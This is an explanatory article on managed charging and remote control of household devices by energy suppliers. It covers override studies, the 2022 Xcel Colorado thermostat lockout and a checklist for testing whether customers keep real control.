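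Brattle's *Demonstrating the Full Value of Managed Electric Vehicle Charging* (2026), a study of EnergyHub's product, calls this direct control "active" managed charging. In most such programmes, the software must reach a target charge by the time the customer needs the car, and the customer can override it. "Passive" managed charging only sends price signals. Suppliers have good reason to want direct control, because cars may all charge at once if everyone's cheap period starts at the same time. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, found that time-of-use prices created new and larger peaks this way, while central control avoided them.

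Businesses can also let their own site's system control how they reduce demand. *Direct versus Facility Centric Load Control for Automated Demand Response*, an older paper, contrasts this with third-party control of specific equipment. Suppose a cold store has agreed to use 300 kW less for an hour. Under direct control, the aggregator switches off particular compressors. Under facility-centric control, the aggregator requests the reduction and the store's own system selects which rooms can wait for cooling, so a delivery of fish that arrived too warm stays on full cooling. *Effects of Granular Control on Customers' Perspective and Behavior*, older work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, suggests that control over individual loads lets businesses adapt to changing needs, and that a clear display of the automation can build trust.

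### Three ways to lose control

Customers can lose agency because they don't understand a price, can't control a device, or can't leave. Solving one of these problems may not help with the others.

A price can be hard to understand even when the amounts are small. *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a Canadian experiment in which households earned C$1 for cutting their electricity use by 10% during a three-hour peak event, C$2 for 30% and C$3 for 50%. The researchers measured each cut against a baseline, the household's average use in the same hours of the last five weekdays without an event. They sensibly kept this formula secret so that nobody could inflate their baseline, but as a result a participant who expected C$2 and received C$1 couldn't check the calculation.

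Other customers understand the price but still can't make the heat pump run. Leaving the provider can be difficult for contractual or technical reasons. For example, if a charger accepts commands only from the provider's server, the customer may be unable to use it after the contract ends. Customers may also have few alternatives. Niet and colleagues warn that large energy platforms can spread their costs over more users and push out smaller platforms.

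*Dataset on residential electricity load profiles in Switzerland* (2026) describes a Swiss pilot in which customers had a grid tariff with fixed daily periods, one that could change every 15 minutes, or a flat one combined with direct control of their devices by the pilot. The pilot guaranteed that nobody would pay more than under the standard tariff. This guarantee is useful because it limits the cost of misunderstanding a price, but it gives customers no extra control over a water heater. Of the 606 participants' meters in the dataset, only 66 had the pilot's control of a water heater or heat pump, and 18 belonged to customers with at least one controlled charging session.

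### Where learned models affect retail prices

A supplier can change its price every few minutes without using a learned model. It might charge the wholesale price plus €0.05 per kWh, so that a wholesale price of €250 per MWh becomes €0.30 per kWh. A customer can check this sum, but it is much harder to check a price that a learned model has set by predicting what the customer will accept.

There is published evidence of AI timing car charging under a retail tariff. Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Charge*, evaluated a large tariff whose software controls car charging in response to real-time wholesale prices. Bernard, Hackett and colleagues, in *The Impact of Dynamic Prices on Electric Vehicle Public Charging Demand*, studied changing prices by experimentally lowering the price at about a fifth of the chargers in a British network with about 110,000 customers. Nothing indicates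 that a learned model set the discount.

In this literature, setting retail prices with a learned model is only a proposal. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) cites a design in which aggregators would set charging prices using deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. Suppliers may already use something similar without publishing it.

Such a model could learn to charge inattentive customers more. Suppose one customer switches supplier whenever the price exceeds €0.28 per kWh and another never switches. A model that maximises profit might charge the first €0.28 and the second €0.35. The second customer would pay €1.96 more for 28 kWh and never see the other price. A supplier can prevent this by offering everyone in an area the same price, or by keeping individual switching behaviour out of the model. An auditor could check for it by rerunning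 the price calculation with only the customer's history changed.

### The Colorado thermostats of August 2022

On 30 August 2022, customers of the utility Xcel Energy in Colorado found that they couldn't turn up their air conditioning. They had joined AC Rewards, a programme that lets Xcel adjust their thermostats when demand is high. Xcel confirmed to the television station Denver7 that the lock affected 22,000 customers and lasted for hours (*Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*).

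One resident, Tony Talarico, said the thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C) and that he could normally override such a message. On social media, others reported indoor temperatures of up to 88°F (31°C). Xcel said it was the first time in the programme's six years that customers couldn't override their thermostats. It blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning.

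The reports disagree about the size of the programme. Boston 25 News puts total membership at 22,000, while KNSI (2022), a Minnesota radio station, puts it at roughly 45,600. If KNSI is right, the lock affected about half the members. Fox Business' *Colorado utility company locks 22,000 thermostats in 90 degree weather* also describes the 22,000 as customers Xcel had locked out, so Boston 25 News may have mistaken the number locked out for the total membership.

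Xcel defended itself by saying that the programme is voluntary and that customers agree to give up some control in return for a $100 credit and $25 a year. Talarico said he had no idea that the thermostat could be locked. Both accounts can be true, because a customer who has overridden the thermostat for years has little reason to suspect that this will be impossible in an emergency.

There is a reasonable case for an emergency lock, because if everyone overrides the programme when the grid is short of power, the result may be a power cut. But customers should agree to the lock separately from the ordinary adjustments, and the agreement should state the highest temperature, the longest duration and how someone with a medical condition can opt out. The reports don't suggest that a learned model or a trading algorithm was involved, but any company with remote control of devices could repeat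 Xcel's mistake.

### Who signs up, and who overrides

Most owners of electric cars may not want this kind of control. In an experiment in San Mateo County, California, Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026), in *If you build it, they may not come*, offered managed charging to 5,432 of 12,174 households. The households hadn't volunteered beforehand, so the share that enrolled is close to a real enrolment rate. Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, used 2019 data from Ontario, where a thermostat company encouraged some customers to activate a feature that reduces cooling when electricity is expensive.

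| Experiment | Who received the offer | Who joined | Overrides and departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burlig and colleagues, car charging | 5,432 households with an electric car | 1.0% without payment, 4.6% for $40 a month | About 20% of members never used managed charging, and five households left |
| Bailey and colleagues, heating, hot water and car charging | 423 users of a utility's app, for automatic control | 42% | Participants opted devices out 4% of the time |
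| Blonz and colleagues, air conditioning | 1,319 owners of smart thermostats | 80% accepted the software update, 28% activated the price feature | Owners overrode their settings on about 5% of summer days |

The rates differ partly because the experiments recruited different kinds of people. The Canadian households had already downloaded the utility's app, and those in Ontario had agreed to share thermostat data for research. The Californian households received an email, so some of the 95% who declined $40 a month may never have read it. Even so, one might expect unusually high interest from them, because they live in a wealthy area near Silicon Valley with many early buyers of electric cars.

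Burlig and colleagues infer some of the reasons from what people did. Twice as many households agreed to share only their charging data as agreed to unpaid managed charging, so privacy can't be the only concern. A payment of $5 a month removed the difference. But only about 2% accepted either offer, which could reflect distrust, a dislike of sharing data or lack of interest. ACEEE (2026), an American energy-efficiency organisation, also says some owners hesitate to share control with a utility. It quotes a manager at WeaveGrid who recommends telling customers they can override the schedule "at any time".

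An override button matters even when people seldom use it. In Ontario, 1,649 of the 2,133 thermostat owners (77%) overrode either their own programme or the price feature at some point. They did so on 2.8% of days below 70°F and more than 6% of days above 80°F. Overrides are therefore more common in hot weather, when an aggregator most wants to reduce demand. In the Canadian experiment, thermostats accounted for 90% of the devices that people opted out, perhaps because people notice a cold room sooner than a delayed water heater.

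A low departure rate doesn't prove that customers are satisfied either. Of the 124 Californian households that joined, five (about 4%) left, but members had little reason to leave because they could charge without management every night and still receive their monthly payment.

### The case for leaving it to the software

Once customers have joined, automation cuts their peak consumption much more than asking them to act. Bailey and colleagues compared three groups over 17 months. Consumption during peak events fell by 26.3% in the group whose consumption the utility reduced automatically, 4.8% in the group that could switch off devices through an app, and 5.3% in the group that had to do everything by hand. On average, the app made no measurable difference compared with manual control, even though it required only a tap on a phone.

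Doubling the top reward at some events, from C$3 to C$6, had no clear effect. Many people don't think a dollar or two is worth an evening of monitoring their electricity use. On event days when people didn't open the app, the automatic group still reduced its consumption by about 22%, compared with 2% in the other groups.

Metcalfe and colleagues report that their managed tariff reduced household demand in peak hours by 42%, with few overrides. They found similar override behaviour in Britain, the United States, Germany and Spain. Metcalfe is also chief economist at Centre for Net Zero (Transport + Energy, 2025), which belongs to Octopus Energy, a supplier that sells managed charging. The result is plausible, but it describes people who accepted the tariff. Burlig and colleagues say enrolment in Metcalfe's experiment was about as low as in their own.

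Electric car owners can shift their charging without automation if the payment is worthwhile. In the experiment in *Show Me the Money!*, they shifted it substantially when paid but returned to their old habits when the payments stopped. Appeals without money had no detectable effect.

This evidence shows that people rarely manage prices themselves, but it doesn't show that they prefer automation. In Canada, 59% accepted the manual programme and 42% accepted the automatic one, though the gap was partly due to the electrician's visit that the automatic programme required. In California, only 3% to 4% accepted a tariff with a larger difference between peak and off-peak prices, and most people wanted neither option.

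The Ontario feature lets customers set how strongly it may change the temperature, on a scale from 1 to 5. The default is 4, and few customers changed it. Blonz and colleagues argue that people's occasional overrides show they aren't just passively accepting the default. This argument is convincing for the temperature on a particular afternoon, but less so for the scale setting, because a customer may override the thermostat on a hot day without remembering that the scale exists.

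The average discomfort was small, about a quarter of a degree Fahrenheit in peak hours, and the saving was C$0.22 to C$0.29 a day. Two-thirds of the households felt no extra discomfort because they were usually out. The discomfort fell on people who stay at home during the day, such as pensioners or home workers, so the app should ask whether anyone is usually home then before choosing a default.

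### A car that needs 28 kWh by morning

A driver comes home at 18:00 and needs 28 kWh in the car by 07:00. The 7 kW charger takes four hours, so charging can wait until 03:00. Charging then costs €2.80 at the night price of €0.10 per kWh. Overriding the delay to charge at once costs €8.40 at €0.30 per kWh, which is €5.60 more. The example ignores charging losses.

The driver should see both choices, "ready at 07:00 for €2.80" and "ready at 22:00 for €8.40", before deciding. The screen should also show that charging has been delayed on purpose and that the charger isn't broken.

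Starting to charge at 03:00 leaves no spare time, so a half-hour power cut would leave the car 3.5 kWh short. The driver should therefore be able to set a safety margin as well as the departure time and the amount of charge. It is also useful to let the driver set a minimum amount to charge immediately. Charging 7 kWh at 18:00 adds €1.40 to the cost and gives the car roughly 40 km of range if somebody has to drive to a hospital at midnight. If a car or home battery can feed electricity back, the owner should also choose how far the software may discharge it.

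Customers should be able to reverse an override. Suppose the driver chooses immediate charging at 18:00 but cancels the evening trip at 19:00. By then the car has received 7 kWh. The other 21 kWh need three hours, so the software can wait until 04:00 to resume charging. The override then costs €1.40 instead of €5.60.

An override button can pass a technical test and still give the driver little control. If the supplier pays a €10 monthly bonus and cancels it after a single override, charging at once costs the driver €15.60. Of that, €5.60 reflects the price of electricity and €10 is a penalty for overriding. The screen should at least show the full amount.

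Hidden defaults are harder to notice. If the app returns to automatic mode after 30 minutes, the driver who presses "charge now" at 18:00 will find only 3.5 kWh in the car at 22:00. If the app assumes departure at 09:00 and the driver never sees that setting, charging may start at 05:00 and the car will have only 14 kWh at 07:00.

To keep the pool of cars reliable, suppliers can plan for a predictable number of overrides instead of penalising them. If 10% of the 600 drivers override, the supplier loses 0.42 of its 4.2 MWh, so it can sell about 3.8 MWh. It needs a larger margin on evenings when many people may override at once, for instance before a holiday.

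### A test of real control

A supplier, regulator or consumer organisation can test all this with an ordinary customer account. The same test works for a business if someone who runs the site does it.

| Condition | How to test it | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits | Ask a customer to find the latest finishing time, the highest temperature and any emergency exception | The exception appears only in the contract |
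| A working override | Use it during a peak event and measure the power at the device | The device doesn't respond, automatic control returns without notice, or the customer loses a bonus that the screen didn't mention |
| A reason for each unusual action | Choose a night when charging started much later than usual and ask why | The app says only "optimised for you" |
| Access to data | Download a month of prices, instructions, meter readings and overrides, then recalculate the bill | The customer sees only an estimated saving |
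| Exit without losing the device | End the contract and charge the car the same evening | The charger needs the old provider's server |

A provider that has subsidised a device can fairly ask for some of the money back if the customer leaves early. If it paid €600 towards a charger in return for a three-year contract, a customer who leaves after two years might repay €200. The charger should work whether or not they have settled the bill.

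The override test should include a simulated emergency. AC Rewards could have passed a test without one on any ordinary peak day in its first six years, because customers could still change the temperature on those days.
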